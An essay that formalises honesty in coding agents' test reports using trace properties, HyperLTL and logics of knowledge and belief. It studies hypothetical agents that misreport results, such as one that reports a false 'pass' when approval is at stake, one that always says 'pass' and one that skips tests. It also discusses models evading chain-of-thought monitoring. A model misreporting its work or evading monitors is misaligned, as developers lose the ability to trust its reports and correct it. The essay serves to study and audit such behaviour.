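A defender of the one-trace view can account for the reader by fixing her expectations in advance. Let E be the set of traces that the developer considers possible. When she receives a message, she keeps only the traces in E that contain it, and she is certain of whatever holds in all of them.

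She is falsely certain on a trace t if she has ruled out the true fact, which means that every trace in E with the message of t shows some other fact. So she is not falsely certain exactly when at least one trace in E has both the same message and the same fact as t. The allowed traces are therefore

P_E = { t : some t′ ∈ E has m(t′) = m(t) and x(t′) = x(t) }

Since E is fixed, membership in P_E depends on t alone. A system T never makes this developer falsely certain if and only if T ⊆ P_E, so the requirement is a trace property relative to E. (A message that occurs nowhere in E leaves her with no possible runs, and the formula counts this as a breach. A modeller should therefore put every message the agent might send into E.)

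Now let E be the truthful system, {(pass, "pass"), (fail, "fail")}. The four possible traces come out as follows.

| Trace | What the developer concludes | Allowed by P_E? |
|---|---|---|
| (pass, "pass") | the code passes, which is true | yes |
| (fail, "fail") | the code fails, which is true | yes |
| (fail, "pass") | the code passes, which is false | no |
| (pass, "fail") | the code fails, which is false | no |

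The always-pass system breaks this rule whenever the code fails, and the reversed-code system breaks it in every run. The closure argument depended on the reversed-code system not being deceptive, which was true only because the developer knew the code. The system would mislead a developer who took "pass" in its ordinary sense. The four traces alone could not give a reason to prefer the truthful rule to the reversed one, but fixing E does.

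The rule can also use probabilities, which are less demanding than certainty. Suppose the developer's fixed expectations match the earlier example, where the agent reports one in five failures as a pass. The rule could be that a message must not lower the probability she gives to the true fact. The trace (fail, "pass") lowers it and breaks the rule, while the other two traces raise it. Each trace can again be judged without comparing it with the system's other runs, because that comparison is already built into her expectations.

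This suits a first-time user, or a vendor who has published what "the tests passed" is supposed to mean, better than it suits a regular user. Suppose a developer starts with the truthful E, then merges broken code that the agent had reported as passing. She learns that this can happen and adds (fail, "pass") to E. The next false "pass" matches an expected trace, so it no longer makes her certain of anything, and the updated rule permits it even though the original rule would still forbid it.

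Keeping the old E can also miss real deception. If a developer has worked with the reversed-code system for months and it suddenly reports "pass" for code that passes, she will conclude that the code fails. Yet this report satisfies the truthful E. As in the joke about Pinsk, a true statement misleads a hearer who expects a false one.

If the hearer learns everything about the system, E becomes T. Then every trace t in T is its own match in E, so T ⊆ P_T holds for every system. A hearer who knows exactly which runs are possible is never falsely certain, even if the agent says "pass" every time, because she knows not to conclude anything from it. (The developer misled by the always-pass system also knew the system, but she assumed success by default and was not certain of it.) An agent whose habits everyone knows therefore always satisfies a rule against false certainty, however useless its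 reports are.

A defender of the one-trace view can reasonably answer some of this by treating all the sessions with one developer as a single long trace and computing E at each point from what she has seen so far. The requirement is then a trace property again. But people also learn from colleagues, documentation and the news, none of which is in the log. The rule also needs a theory of how she learns, which an auditor would have to justify with evidence from outside the trace.

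### Belief and aim as entries in the log

The remaining parts of Carson's definition concern the speaker. Let *b* be true when the agent believes that the code passes, *g* when it aims to make the developer believe so, and *misled* when its message makes a developer with expectations E falsely certain that the code passes. The rule against deceiving her about this becomes

**G** ¬(misled ∧ ¬b ∧ g)

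Here *b* and *g* are plain labels, although a logic can also treat belief as an operator. The rule is a trace property relative to E, and it handles the earlier problem cases. The label *b* is true for an agent that honestly misreads a failed log and false for the fresh-log agent. The label *g* is false for the forgotten template and true for the stakes-driven agent when it reports a false pass to win approval. If the labels are right, the closure argument no longer applies here.

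This view therefore depends on where the labels come from. No instrument supplies *b* or *g* for a deployed agent, though researchers can build test models whose beliefs they know by construction. The usual proposed source is the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is the text it produces while working towards an answer. Developers already monitor this text. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said it monitors the full record of the model's internal use, including this reasoning.

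OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that the new model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's and that the model has more control over what it writes in that reasoning. Gizmodo quotes the model's safety documentation as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, and notes that a 2025 paper with co-authors from OpenAI called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI adds that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that the model is less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

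Written reasoning is still useful despite these findings. If an agent writes that it will hide a failed test to get its work accepted, and then does so, an auditor has strong evidence of *g*. Reasoning that looks innocent is harder to judge. Suppose one agent misreads a failed log and writes "the log shows a full pass", while another reads the log correctly but writes the same sentence to get approval. Their traces are identical, including the reasoning, so no rule on the trace can separate them. The run with the regular expression is similarly ambiguous. The agent wrote that the current behaviour was correct, which it could have written because it was honestly mistaken or because it wanted to justify discarding an awkward result. Putting such labels into the reward makes this worse, because the agent then gets more reward for writing innocent reasoning whether or not it behaves innocently.

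*g* has a more basic difficulty. Part of what separates the stakes-driven agent from the template is that it would have told the truth if nothing had been at stake. An engineer can add this to the log as a label, "would have reported the failure at s = nothing", but the label describes another run. An engineer could likewise copy the whole set T into every trace, which would turn any hyperproperty into a trace property, because each trace would then show which system it came from. Clarkson and Schneider's definitions permit this because they leave open what a state contains. But an auditor with only one run can't check the label, because she has to run the agent again with different stakes to fill it in.

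## The view that honesty is a comparison between runs

The label "would have reported the failure at s = nothing" is a claim about a second run, so it seems simpler for the rule to refer to that run explicitly. On this view, honesty is a relation between an agent's runs. Two runs with the same evidence should have the same message whatever is at stake, and two runs with different facts should have different messages. An engineer can write both requirements as short formulas in HyperLTL, an extension of linear temporal logic that compares traces.

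### How HyperLTL works

Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL because a formula of linear temporal logic describes only one trace at a time. A HyperLTL formula starts with a list of quantifiers, each of which picks a trace of the system and names it. "∀π" means "for every trace π of the system" and "∃π" means "for some trace π". After the quantifiers comes an ordinary temporal formula in which every proposition carries the name of a trace. Finkbeiner gives the grammar in two lines:

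φ ::= ∃π. φ | ∀π. φ | ψ

ψ ::= a_π | ¬ψ | ψ ∧ ψ | **X** ψ | ψ **U** ψ

Here *a* is a basic proposition, **X** means "at the next step" and **U** means "until". The operators **G** and **W** are abbreviations defined from these. All quantifiers come at the front of a formula, so a new trace cannot be introduced halfway through a run.

A formula is true or false of the system's set of traces, T. The formula ∀π. φ is true if φ is true for every trace in T that π could name, and ∃π. φ is true if φ is true for at least one. The proposition a_π is true at step i if a holds at step i of the trace named π. The temporal operators move along all the named traces in parallel, so **G**(a_π ↔ a_π′) means that at every step, a holds in both traces or in neither.

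Because the runs share a clock, the formula compares the wrong steps if an agent reads its test log at step 5 in one run and at step 7 in another. Clarkson and colleagues deal with this by allowing runs to pause in a state and comparing only pairs of runs whose public events line up.

The order of the quantifiers matters. *HyPOLE* (Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with whole numbers. "For all x and all y, x < y" is false, but "for every x there is a y with x < y" is true, because y can depend on x (for example, y = x + 1).

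### Two security formulas

With *low* for the public input and *out* for the public output, Finkbeiner writes observational determinism as

∀π ∀π′. (low_π ↔ low_π′) → **G**(out_π ↔ out_π′)

The formula requires that any two runs whose public inputs agree at the start have public outputs that agree at every step. The secret input does not appear in the formula, so this must hold even if the two runs have different secrets, which means the public output cannot depend on the secret. A program breaks the rule if it copies a secret variable into a public one, or if it sets the public variable to 1 when the secret is 0 and to 0 otherwise.

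The second formula expresses noninference, a version of noninterference. With *high* for the secret input, it reads

∀π ∃π′. **G**(¬high_π′ ∧ (low_π ↔ low_π′) ∧ (out_π ↔ out_π′))

For every run, there is another that has no secret input and looks the same to the public user at every step, so she can never rule out that the secret input was absent. The system may still behave randomly, because the formula requires only that a matching run exist.

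### Two candidate rules for honest reports

Neither of the following rules comes from the security literature, but both have close relatives there. The first is indifference to stakes:

∀π ∀π′. **G**(o_π ↔ o_π′) → **G**(m_π ↔ m_π′)

For any two runs, if the agent sees the same evidence throughout, it sends the same messages throughout. Since o and m have more than two values, "↔" here means agreement on every proposition that encodes a value. The stakes s are missing from the formula, just as the secret is missing from observational determinism. If an agent obeys the rule, then s, the time of day, and the developer's mood can't affect its message unless they are part of the evidence.

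The second rule is informativeness:

∀π ∀π′. **G**(m_π ↔ m_π′) → (x_π ↔ x_π′)

Informativeness requires that, for any two runs, if the messages agree throughout, then the code passes in both or fails in both. This condition separated the eight harmless systems from the seven misleading ones in the four-trace example. Finkbeiner also uses HyperLTL to write a related rule for error-resistant codes, which requires the code words for two different inputs to differ in at least d places, so that noise on the line cannot easily turn one into the other. Informativeness is the case d = 1, where the input is whether the code passes and the code word is the message.

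Both formulas can miss deception when a session continues after the first report. Suppose an agent sees the same failed test log in two runs, but reports "pass" in the first and "fail" in the second because the stakes differ. In the first run, the developer merges the code and the agent sees a deployment log. In the second, she sends the code back and the agent sees a new test log. The evidence now differs between the runs, so the "if" part of indifference is false and the pair satisfies the rule, even though the messages differed before the evidence did.

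A formula that Finkbeiner uses to say that some variables depend only on others closes this gap:

∀π ∀π′. (o_π ↮ o_π′) **R** (m_π ↔ m_π′)

The operator **R**, "release", requires the right side to hold up to and including the first step at which the left side is true, or forever if that step never comes. Messages must therefore agree up to and including the first step at which the evidence differs, because the agent needs at least one step between reading a log and reporting on it. Two finite runs are enough to prove any breach, so this version is a 2-safety property.

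Informativeness has a similar weakness because it compares whole conversations. An agent satisfies the formula even if it says "pass" whether or not the code works and corrects itself a month after the merge. A stricter rule would set a deadline for the correction. In the examples below, each run has one piece of evidence and one message, so the simple formulas are enough.

### Five speakers

The first four speakers in the table see a complete and accurate test log, and the fifth has no log. Each speaker can have either nothing or the developer's approval at stake.

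| Speaker | Message when the code passes | Message when the code fails | Indifferent to stakes? | Informative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | "pass" | "fail" | yes | yes |
| Reversed-code | "fail" | "pass" | yes | yes |
| Always-pass | "pass" | "pass" | yes | no |
| Stakes-driven | "pass" | "fail", but "pass" if approval is at stake | no | no |
| Always-unknown | "unknown" | "unknown" | yes | no |

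In two runs with the same failed log, the stakes-driven agent reports "fail" when nothing is at stake and "pass" when approval is at stake. This pair of runs violates indifference. The forgotten template satisfies indifference because its message never varies. A rule on single traces could not separate the two, because both produce the same false "pass" from a failed log when approval is at stake.

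But the always-pass speaker also ignores the stakes. Its message never changes, so it satisfies every rule that only forbids the message from depending on something, even when the message is false.

Indifference also compares only runs in T. If a vendor deploys the stakes-driven agent only where approval is at stake, all its traces look like those of the always-pass speaker, so the agent satisfies Indifference. Removing runs from T can never make a true formula false if all its quantifiers are ∀, so an auditor has to include runs in which she has varied the stakes herself.

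Coding agents produce much of their own evidence, which creates a second loophole. An agent might skip the tests whenever approval is at stake and then truthfully say "unknown". Its messages still depend only on the evidence, but the stakes have affected what evidence it gathered. To catch this, the rule has to compare the agent's actions as well as its reports, and require the same tests in two runs with the same starting point, whether or not approval is at stake.

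Requiring informativeness rules out the always-pass speaker, but it also rules out the speaker with no log. The only honest thing that speaker can say is "unknown", whether the code passes or fails, so its message doesn't show which happened. The truthful speaker would also fail this requirement if some of its logs broke off halfway and it admitted this.

A fairer rule would ask the message to settle what the evidence shows. Let v be the verdict of the log, which is *pass*, *fail* or *none*, and replace the fact with it:

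∀π ∀π′. **G**(m_π ↔ m_π′) → (v_π ↔ v_π′)

The speaker without a log now satisfies the rule, because its verdict is *none* in every run. The always-pass speaker still breaks it, because it says "pass" with both verdicts. A speaker with a good log who always says "unknown" would break it too. However, the rule no longer guarantees the developer anything about the code, since the stale-log agent satisfies it with out-of-date logs.

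None of these rules rejects the reversed code, because they test messages only for equality. Swapping "pass" and "fail" throughout a system does not change which messages are equal, so the truthful and reversed-code systems satisfy exactly the same rules of this kind.

An engineer can exclude the reversed code by adding a clause about single runs, such as "never say 'pass' when the log shows a failure". HyperLTL permits this because it is closed under conjunction, as Beutner, Carral and colleagues note in *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (2022). They recommend splitting a specification into a temporal formula that every trace must satisfy by itself and a usually simpler formula that compares traces.

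The comparison still excludes behavior that the single-run clause allows. Suppose the clause lets an agent decline to give a result. When nothing is at stake, the agent reports failed tests as failures. When approval is at stake, it says "unknown" about the same logs. No run contains a false claim, and each run could also have come from an agent with a consistent policy, either always reporting failures or always saying "unknown" about them. By the closure argument, any trace property that permits both policies must also permit the mixture. A single pair of runs is enough to show that the mixture violates indifference. Indifference also eases the earlier problem with omissions, because it requires only that the stakes not affect what the agent leaves out and need not list what a report must contain.

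### One flow to forbid and one to require

The table shows why noninterference alone is a poor model of honesty. Noninterference only requires that public outputs not depend on secret inputs. Honesty requires that the message not depend on the stakes, and also that it depend on the fact, or at least on the evidence.

*Required Information Release* (Chong, 2012) studies systems that have a duty to inform. Pharmaceutical companies in many countries, for example, must report all results of a clinical trial, including negative ones. The paper's main example is a program that must print the last four digits of a credit card. One faulty version prints 0 if those digits are below 5,000 and 1 otherwise, so the output depends on the digits but doesn't reveal them. Another faulty version prints every number from 0 to 9,999 in order. Its output includes the right digits but is the same for every card,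 so the reader learns nothing from it, just as a listener learns nothing from the always-pass speaker.

A third version multiplies two large primes, prints the product, and hides the digits so that recovering them requires the smaller prime. The output determines the digits in principle, so this program would satisfy the informativeness formula even though nobody can factor the product in practice. A coding agent could do something similar by attaching 10,000 lines of raw output instead of a summary.

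For this reason Chong requires the rule to specify both what information the program must release and how the reader obtains it. Suppose the required information is the log's verdict, and the reader takes "pass" and "fail" in their ordinary senses. Then in every run where the message gives a verdict, that verdict must match the log's. The reversed-code system breaks this rule, but would satisfy it if the rule specified the reversed reading.

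Chong points out that the rule is a trace property again once the reading is fixed. Fixing the developer's expectations E had the same effect. The upper limit on what a program may release remains a comparison between runs, because it requires two runs that agree on the permitted information to look alike to the reader. Chong combines the two limits into one condition, called bounded release. For a coding agent, the log would be the permitted information and its verdict would be the required part. This division suggests that the comparison view is strongest on stakes, since a defender of one-trace rules can handle informativeness by specifying how the developer reads the messages.

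Researchers already train language models on something like indifference. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) describe *consistency training*, which teaches a model to behave identically on a prompt with and without an irrelevant cue, such as a leading question. One of their methods enforced this on the outputs of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and another on its internal activations, and both made the model less susceptible to such cues. *Position* (2026) writes the target as f(g(x)) = f(x), where x is now the prompt, g changes it in a way that should not matter, and f is the model. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, violates this equation.

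The equation doesn't determine which of two conflicting answers should change, so a trainer could also satisfy it by making the model agree with everybody. *Position* notes that consistency training has amplified sycophancy in some models that researchers built to study it. The title of another paper, *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), states a limitation that fits the table, where the speaker that always says "pass" is the least affected by cues.

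A trainer could also use HyperLTL formulas directly. Rafieioskouei and colleagues turn a formula into a numerical score for how well sampled runs satisfy it, then use standard reinforcement learning to raise the score. They apply this to StarCraft battles and forest firefighting, where one formula requires a medical drone to stay within range of a firefighting drone until the firefighting drone reaches its goal. The method may not work as well for reports in plain English, because a program would first have to decide whether two messages are the same.

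### Same content in different words

An honest speaker uses different words with different people. An agent might tell a programmer that "test_login fails with a timeout" and tell her manager that "signing in doesn't work yet". This violates Indifference as written, because the evidence is the same but the messages differ. OpenAI (2025) expects its models to adapt in this way. Under its Model Spec, which sets out how the models should behave, a user's request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.

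The natural reply is to compare messages by content. HyperLTL allows this, since a formula may compare traces on any chosen set of propositions and ignore the others. An engineer adds a label c to the trace for what each message claims, such as *claims a pass*, *claims a failure* or *claims no result*, and compares c in place of m:

∀π ∀π′. **G**(o_π ↔ o_π′) → **G**(c_π ↔ c_π′)

The pirate and the programmer's assistant can now both be honest, but the difficulty has moved to deciding what the label c should record. If c records only the headline claim, an agent can mention a failed test in the first sentence when nothing is at stake and in a footnote when approval is at stake, and the rule treats the two messages as the same. If c also records emphasis and order, the rule forbids harmless changes of style. Paltering makes the label harder to define, because the label has to include what a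 message implies, and "All tests passing" implies to most developers that the defect is gone. Still, the labeller has to judge only whether two messages convey the same thing to the developer, which is easier than judging what the agent believed.

Sometimes the content should vary as well, for instance if the manager asks for a one-line summary. Rules for password checkers solve a similar problem. A checker must reveal whether a password is correct, so Clarkson and colleagues add this to the "if" part of observational determinism: two runs must look alike if their public inputs agree *and* the passwords are both right or both wrong. An engineer can likewise let u stand for the user's request and compare only runs with the same u:

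∀π ∀π′. **G**((o_π ↔ o_π′) ∧ (u_π ↔ u_π′)) → **G**(c_π ↔ c_π′)

The rule lets anything in its "if" part influence the message. If u includes the remark "I'm sure this works now", the rule permits the agent to report a pass because the developer hopes for one. The formula therefore can't determine which features of the audience are legitimate reasons to vary a report.

Language models usually choose their words at random from a probability distribution, so two runs with the same log, stakes and request can end in different claims. The agent then violates indifference even though nothing has influenced it. Macedo and Pacheco (2025), in *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models*, show the same effect with a conference editor, whose decisions on a reviewer's articles should depend only on reviews that this reviewer can see. An editor who always picks the most favourable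 recommendation passes the strict test, but one who picks at random among the recommendations for the article fails it, although no secret is involved. Both editors pass generalized noninterference, the version that requires a third run combining two others. An editor who also draws on the reviews of other articles fails even that version.

A rule for an agent that samples its words can borrow the form of noninference. Let s be true when approval is at stake:

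∀π ∃π′. **G**(¬s_π′ ∧ (o_π ↔ o_π′) ∧ (c_π ↔ c_π′))

The rule is that the agent may make a claim when approval is at stake only if it could have made the same claim on the same evidence with nothing at stake. The stakes-driven agent breaks this rule because it never reports a failed log as a pass when nothing is at stake. But the rule doesn't account for how likely a claim is, so an agent can satisfy it while giving a false "pass" in 90% of runs when approval is at stake and 0.1% of runs otherwise. Clarkson and colleagues left policies about probabilities to future work, and Finkbeiner mentions later extensions that include them.

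### Checking two runs as one

*Specification and Verification of Side Channel Declassification* (2009) notes that standard software model checkers, which search a system's possible behaviour for errors, check one run at a time. The doubled system that reduces 2-safety to ordinary safety lets these tools compare two runs, and building it is called *self-composition*. An engineer copies the program and renames every variable in the copy so that the two halves can't affect each other. She then assumes that the public variables of the two halves are equal at the start and uses the model checker to determine whether they are still equal at the end, which is a property of a single run of the new program.

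*ct-fuzz* (2019), which describes a tool for finding timing leaks, states the construction as a doubled program that runs two copies of the original separately. The doubled program halts when the two executions are not comparable, and crashes when they are comparable but an observer could tell them apart. If the original program never crashes by itself, it is secure exactly when the doubled program never crashes.

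To check indifference to stakes, the doubled system runs two copies of the coding agent. Both start with the same code, but s is *nothing* in one copy and *approval* in the other. A monitor stops the comparison if the test logs differ and raises an alarm if the logs agree but the reports differ. With the stakes-driven agent, both copies read "one failed", but one reports "fail" and the other reports "pass", so the monitor raises the alarm. To check informativeness, the monitor raises the alarm when the reports agree but the facts differ, so the two copies must start with different code.

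The engineer can also choose how to interleave the steps of the copies. *Property Directed Self Composition* (2019) explains that any fair interleaving gives the same verdict, but some make the proof far harder. A typical proof needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. For one interleaving of a small example program, no invariant strong enough for the proof can be written in a standard language of integer arithmetic.

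Self-composition works for formulas that use only ∀, or only ∃. According to Clarkson and colleagues, it does not seem to work for mixtures such as noninference, because the second run has to be found for each first run. One method for such formulas treats verification as a game in which one player builds the first run step by step and the other tries to build a matching one. If the second player has a winning strategy, the system satisfies the formula. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) describes this method as sound and as needing less computation than the standard one. But the second player may lose only because she can't see the rest of the first run, so a loss doesn't show that the system violates the formula.

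The number of switches between ∀ and ∃ largely determines the cost of verification. Finkbeiner gives these figures for a fixed formula, as the number of states in the system grows:

| Quantifiers | Examples | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All of one kind | observational determinism, indifference, informativeness | nondeterministic logarithmic space (NL) |
| One switch | noninference, the rule for agents that sample | polynomial space (PSPACE) |
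| k switches | – | (k−1)-fold exponential space |

Problems in NL can be solved in polynomial time. For a system with 1,000 states, the doubled system has at most a million pairs of states to explore. For PSPACE problems, the best known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. The standard algorithm turns the body of the formula into an automaton and removes the quantifiers one by one, starting from the innermost. At each switch between "for all" and "there exists", it builds an automaton that accepts exactly what the previous one rejected, which can make the automaton exponentially larger.

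These computational demands limited early tools to small systems. The prototype that Clarkson and colleagues built in 2014 took up to about 10 seconds on systems of at most 10 states and did not scale to 1,000. Newer model checkers do better, but Macedo and Pacheco note that mixed quantifiers are still hard and that some tools need the user to supply the matching runs. A language model with billions of parameters is far too large for any of them, so nobody can currently prove that a coding agent is indifferent to stakes in this way.

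Comparing recorded runs takes much less computation. Finkbeiner describes monitors that store each finished session and compare every new one with those already stored. Indifference and informativeness apply the same way whichever run comes first, so the monitor needs to check each pair only once, or 499,500 pairs for 1,000 sessions. Such a monitor can find a breach but can't prove there is none. It would also have little to compare in ordinary use, because two developers rarely give an agent the same code and get the same test log with different stakes. An auditor will usually have to create such pairs by running the agent twice.

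## The view that honesty is a statement about what the hearer knows or believes

An auditor who compares two runs is often asking what the developer could have worked out. If the code passes in one run and fails in the other, but the agent sends the same messages in both, the developer can't tell from the messages which run she is in. An engineer can state this directly in epistemic temporal logic, which adds to temporal logic an operator for what each party knows, given everything it has observed so far. On this view, honesty depends on what a report leaves the hearer knowing or believing, and other runs matter because they determine what she can rule out.

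### Knowledge as agreement among runs that look alike

The formula K*ₕ*φ means "the hearer knows φ". In *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics*, Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat (2014) define it as true at step i of a run π if φ is true at step i of every run of the system on which the hearer has made the same observations up to that step.

In the running example, the developer observes the message m but not the fact x, the log o or the stakes s. Treat x as the proposition that the code passes. If the truthful agent reports "fail", the code fails in every run with that message, so the developer knows that it fails. If the always-pass agent reports "pass", the code passes in some runs with that message and fails in others, so she doesn't know whether it passes. If the reversed-code agent reports "pass", she knows that the code fails, because the definition of the knowledge operator includes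 the assumption that she knows which runs the system can produce.

An engineer can now require every report to settle the question:

**G**(report → (K*ₕ*x ∨ K*ₕ*¬x))

When each run has one message, this is the informativeness rule in different notation. It works better than the HyperLTL version in longer sessions because K depends only on what the hearer has observed so far. For instance, the agent that always says "pass" at first and corrects itself a month later breaks this rule with its first report.

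The operator also applies to the speaker, here the agent *a*. The rule **G**(claim → K*ₐ*x) permits a claim of success only when the agent's evidence proves it. The stale-log agent breaks this rule even in runs where the code happens to pass, because its log would have looked the same if the code had failed.

However, K describes a hearer who remembers every observation and counts the steps between them. If an agent always takes longer to report after a failure, she knows about the failure from the delay. She also knows every logical consequence of what she knows, so K*ₕ*¬x is true as soon as she receives 10,000 lines of raw output that record a failure, although a real developer may never find it.

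Security engineers use the concept of knowledge mainly to state what an observer must not find out. *Assuming You Knew* (Naumann, 2026) describes confidentiality policies as limits on what an observer with given privileges may know. In one example, a program handles replies to a sensitive yes-or-no question. For each person, it tosses a coin to decide whether to publish the real reply or a random one. The policy lets the public learn the real reply only if the coin selected it. The paper corrects a 2018 framework whose published proof contained a significant flaw, and the proof assistant Rocq has checked the new version.

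Concealment by a coding agent has a similar form:

¬x ∧ K*ₐ*¬x ∧ ¬K*ₕ*¬x

Concealment can be written as a formula that is true when the code fails, the agent knows this and the developer does not. This covers much of what philosophers call withholding information, such as Heidenreich's example of an estate agent who doesn't mention that the last tenant left because of noisy neighbours. The formula is also true in the moment between reading a failed log and reporting it, so a rule against concealment needs a deadline. Concealment also differs from deception, which usually gives the hearer a false belief instead of leaving her ignorant.

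### Nobody can know a falsehood

No run of any system satisfies K*ₕ*x ∧ ¬x, the obvious formula for a deceived developer who believes the code passes (x) when it fails.

To see why, suppose that K*ₕ*x is true at step i of a run π. Then x is true at step i of every run that has looked the same to the hearer up to that step. π is one of these runs, because it looks the same as itself. So x is true at step i of π, and ¬x is false there.

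The proof doesn't depend on what x means, so it works for any statement, hearer and system. Friedman and Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I* includes the result among its axioms for knowledge as K φ ⇒ φ, meaning that whatever an agent knows is true.

A rule that forbids false knowledge is therefore useless, because every system satisfies **G**¬(K*ₕ*x ∧ ¬x), including one that says "pass" every time. Likewise, the hearer whose expectations matched the system exactly was never falsely certain of anything.

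Requiring more knowledge doesn't solve the problem. The rule **G**(¬x → K*ₕ*¬x) would ensure the developer knows about every failure, but an agent working on broken code would violate it before sending its first message. The rule counts all ignorance of failure as a breach, but most ignorance has nothing to do with deception.

To represent a false belief, the logic must allow the actual run to be missing from the runs the hearer considers possible. A logic of belief therefore replaces the axiom that whatever is known is true with a weaker one that rules out believing a contradiction. Friedman and Halpern note that belief usually keeps the other main axioms of knowledge, so people know what they believe and what they don't. Logicians call the resulting system KD45.

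### A logic of lying

*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) presents a logic of lying that uses belief operators instead of knowledge operators because lies produce false beliefs. If agent *a* lies to *b* that p, then *a* believes beforehand that p is false (B_a ¬p), and *b* believes p afterwards if the lie succeeds (B_b p). The liar still believes that p is false, at least when p is a plain fact such as a test result.

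Van Ditmarsch calls an announcement of p truthful if the speaker believes p, lying if the speaker believes ¬p, and bluffing if the speaker believes neither. The fresh-log agent lies when it sees a failure and reports a pass. An agent that reports a pass after reading a log that breaks off halfway is bluffing, unless it has some other reason to believe either result. The stale-log agent's report of a pass is truthful in this sense even when the code fails, because the agent believes it.

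The logic also describes three kinds of hearer, who differ in how they respond to a message that contradicts their beliefs. Suppose a developer has just seen a test fail on her own machine, and the agent reports that all tests passed.

- A credulous developer accepts the report and keeps her old belief too, so her beliefs become inconsistent.
- A sceptical developer rejects the report and goes on believing that a test fails.
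- A revising developer gives up her old belief and accepts the report.

The same lie therefore deceives the revising developer but not the sceptical one.

Messages change beliefs, so they can change whether a statement about beliefs is true. Van Ditmarsch uses a riddle in which Anne and Bill each hear a natural number in private, and both know that the numbers are one apart. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne truthfully says that she doesn't know Bill's number. Bill then lies and says that he knows hers. If Anne believes him, she concludes that he has 1, because with 1 he could have ruled out 0 after her remark and worked out that she had 2. She makes an honest mistake and announces that she knows his number. Bill can now work out that she has 2, because with 4 she could not have drawn that conclusion. Anne's reply has therefore made Bill's earlier lie true, so a checker for statements about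 beliefs has to record when each one was made.

Van Ditmarsch's informal definition of lying includes the intention that the hearer believe p, but he says the logic leaves intention out. The logic therefore does not distinguish a speaker who wants to mislead from one who has some other reason for saying something she disbelieves. Accounting for intention requires a separate operator or a different kind of test.

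In this logic, the modeller decides which situations each person considers possible at the start. An auditor has a set of runs instead, so she also needs a way to infer the developer's beliefs from them.

### Belief as knowledge under an assumption

Moses and Shoham (1993), in *Belief as Defeasible Knowledge*, provide one. Philosophers have often defined knowledge as justified true belief, but Moses and Shoham start from knowledge and define belief as knowledge relative to an assumption. A person believes φ if she knows that φ follows from the assumption. For our developer, the assumption is that the run is one of her expected traces:

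B*ₕ*φ = K*ₕ*(expected → φ)

The hearer believes whatever is true in all the runs that look the same to her as the actual one, leaving out those she doesn't expect.

Suppose the developer works with the stakes-driven agent and expects its reports to be truthful. Only the false "pass" is then unexpected.

| Stakes | Code | Report | What she knows about the code | What she believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
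| nothing | passes | "pass" | nothing | it passes |
| nothing | fails | "fail" | it fails | it fails |
| approval | passes | "pass" | nothing | it passes |
| approval | fails | "pass" | nothing | it passes, which is false |

Three of these runs contain the report "pass", so she can't tell them apart. Since the code fails in one of the three, she doesn't know that it passes. But she doesn't expect that run, and the code passes in the other two, so she believes that it passes. The formula B*ₕ*x ∧ ¬x is true in the last row, whereas the same formula with K in place of B is never true, because she can only know what is true.

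The earlier proof still applies in a weaker form. If the hearer believes φ and the actual run is one she expects, then φ is true, because the actual run is among the runs that look the same to her. So she can hold a false belief only on a run she didn't expect. If she expects every run of the system, she believes exactly what she knows.

The hearer may also expect runs that the agent can't produce. A new user of the reversed-code agent expects truthful reports, but that agent never makes one. If the model contains only the agent's real runs, it contains none of the runs she expects, and the definition gives the wrong result. The modeller therefore has to add the runs of the truthful agent that the user imagines she is using. Then, when the user hears "pass", she considers only the imagined run in which the code passes, and believes that it passes.

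An engineer can write the requirement that she never holds such a false belief in HyperLTL:

∀π ∃π′. expected_π′ ∧ **G**(m_π ↔ m_π′) ∧ (x_π ↔ x_π′)

The formula requires every run to have an expected partner with the same messages and the same fact. The developer then never rules out the truth about the code, because at least one run she considers possible matches it. The stakes-driven agent violates the formula because its false "pass" has no such partner. Expected runs never cause a violation, because each can be its own partner. This formula happens to capture the requirement, although Bozzelli and colleagues prove that HyperLTL and epistemic temporal logic can each express properties that the other cannot.

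The formula closely resembles noninference, but there the partner run keeps an observer from ruling out something harmless that may be false, while here it keeps the hearer from ruling out the truth. As with noninference, an auditor can't refute the formula from a few recorded runs unless she knows that no partner run exists. This is easier to establish here if the developer can list what the hearer expects. If that list is fixed, the requirement becomes a trace property, as it did for the fixed hearer.

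### When no expected run fits the message

Suppose the developer expects only truthful reports, and the agent writes "the tests passed" and an hour later "correction: one test fails". None of the runs she expects contains both messages, so she expects none of the runs that look the same to her as the actual one. The condition "expected → φ" is then true of all those runs, whatever φ is. She therefore believes, by the definition, that the code passes, that it fails, and everything else. Her beliefs are inconsistent, which makes her van Ditmarsch's credulous hearer.

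This happens after every correction of a false belief about a fixed fact. If she believes the code passes, then it passes in all the expected runs that fit the messages so far. Later messages can only remove runs from that group. So either no runs are left, or the code passes in all the remaining runs and she still believes it passes. She can never move from a false belief to a true one, which is clearly not how people read corrections.

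Moses and Shoham consider variants of their definition for cases where the assumption conflicts with what a person knows. Friedman and Halpern replace the single assumption with an ordering of runs by plausibility. One kind of ordering gives each run a degree of surprise, where 0 means unsurprising. A set of runs is as surprising as its least surprising member. The developer believes φ if, among the runs that look the same to her, those where φ is true are less surprising than those where it is false.

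Here is one possible ranking for the developer who receives the correction.

| Code | What the agent writes | Degree of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| passes | "pass" | 0 |
| fails | "fail" | 0 |
| fails | "pass", then a correction | 1 |
| passes | "pass", then a mistaken correction | 2 |

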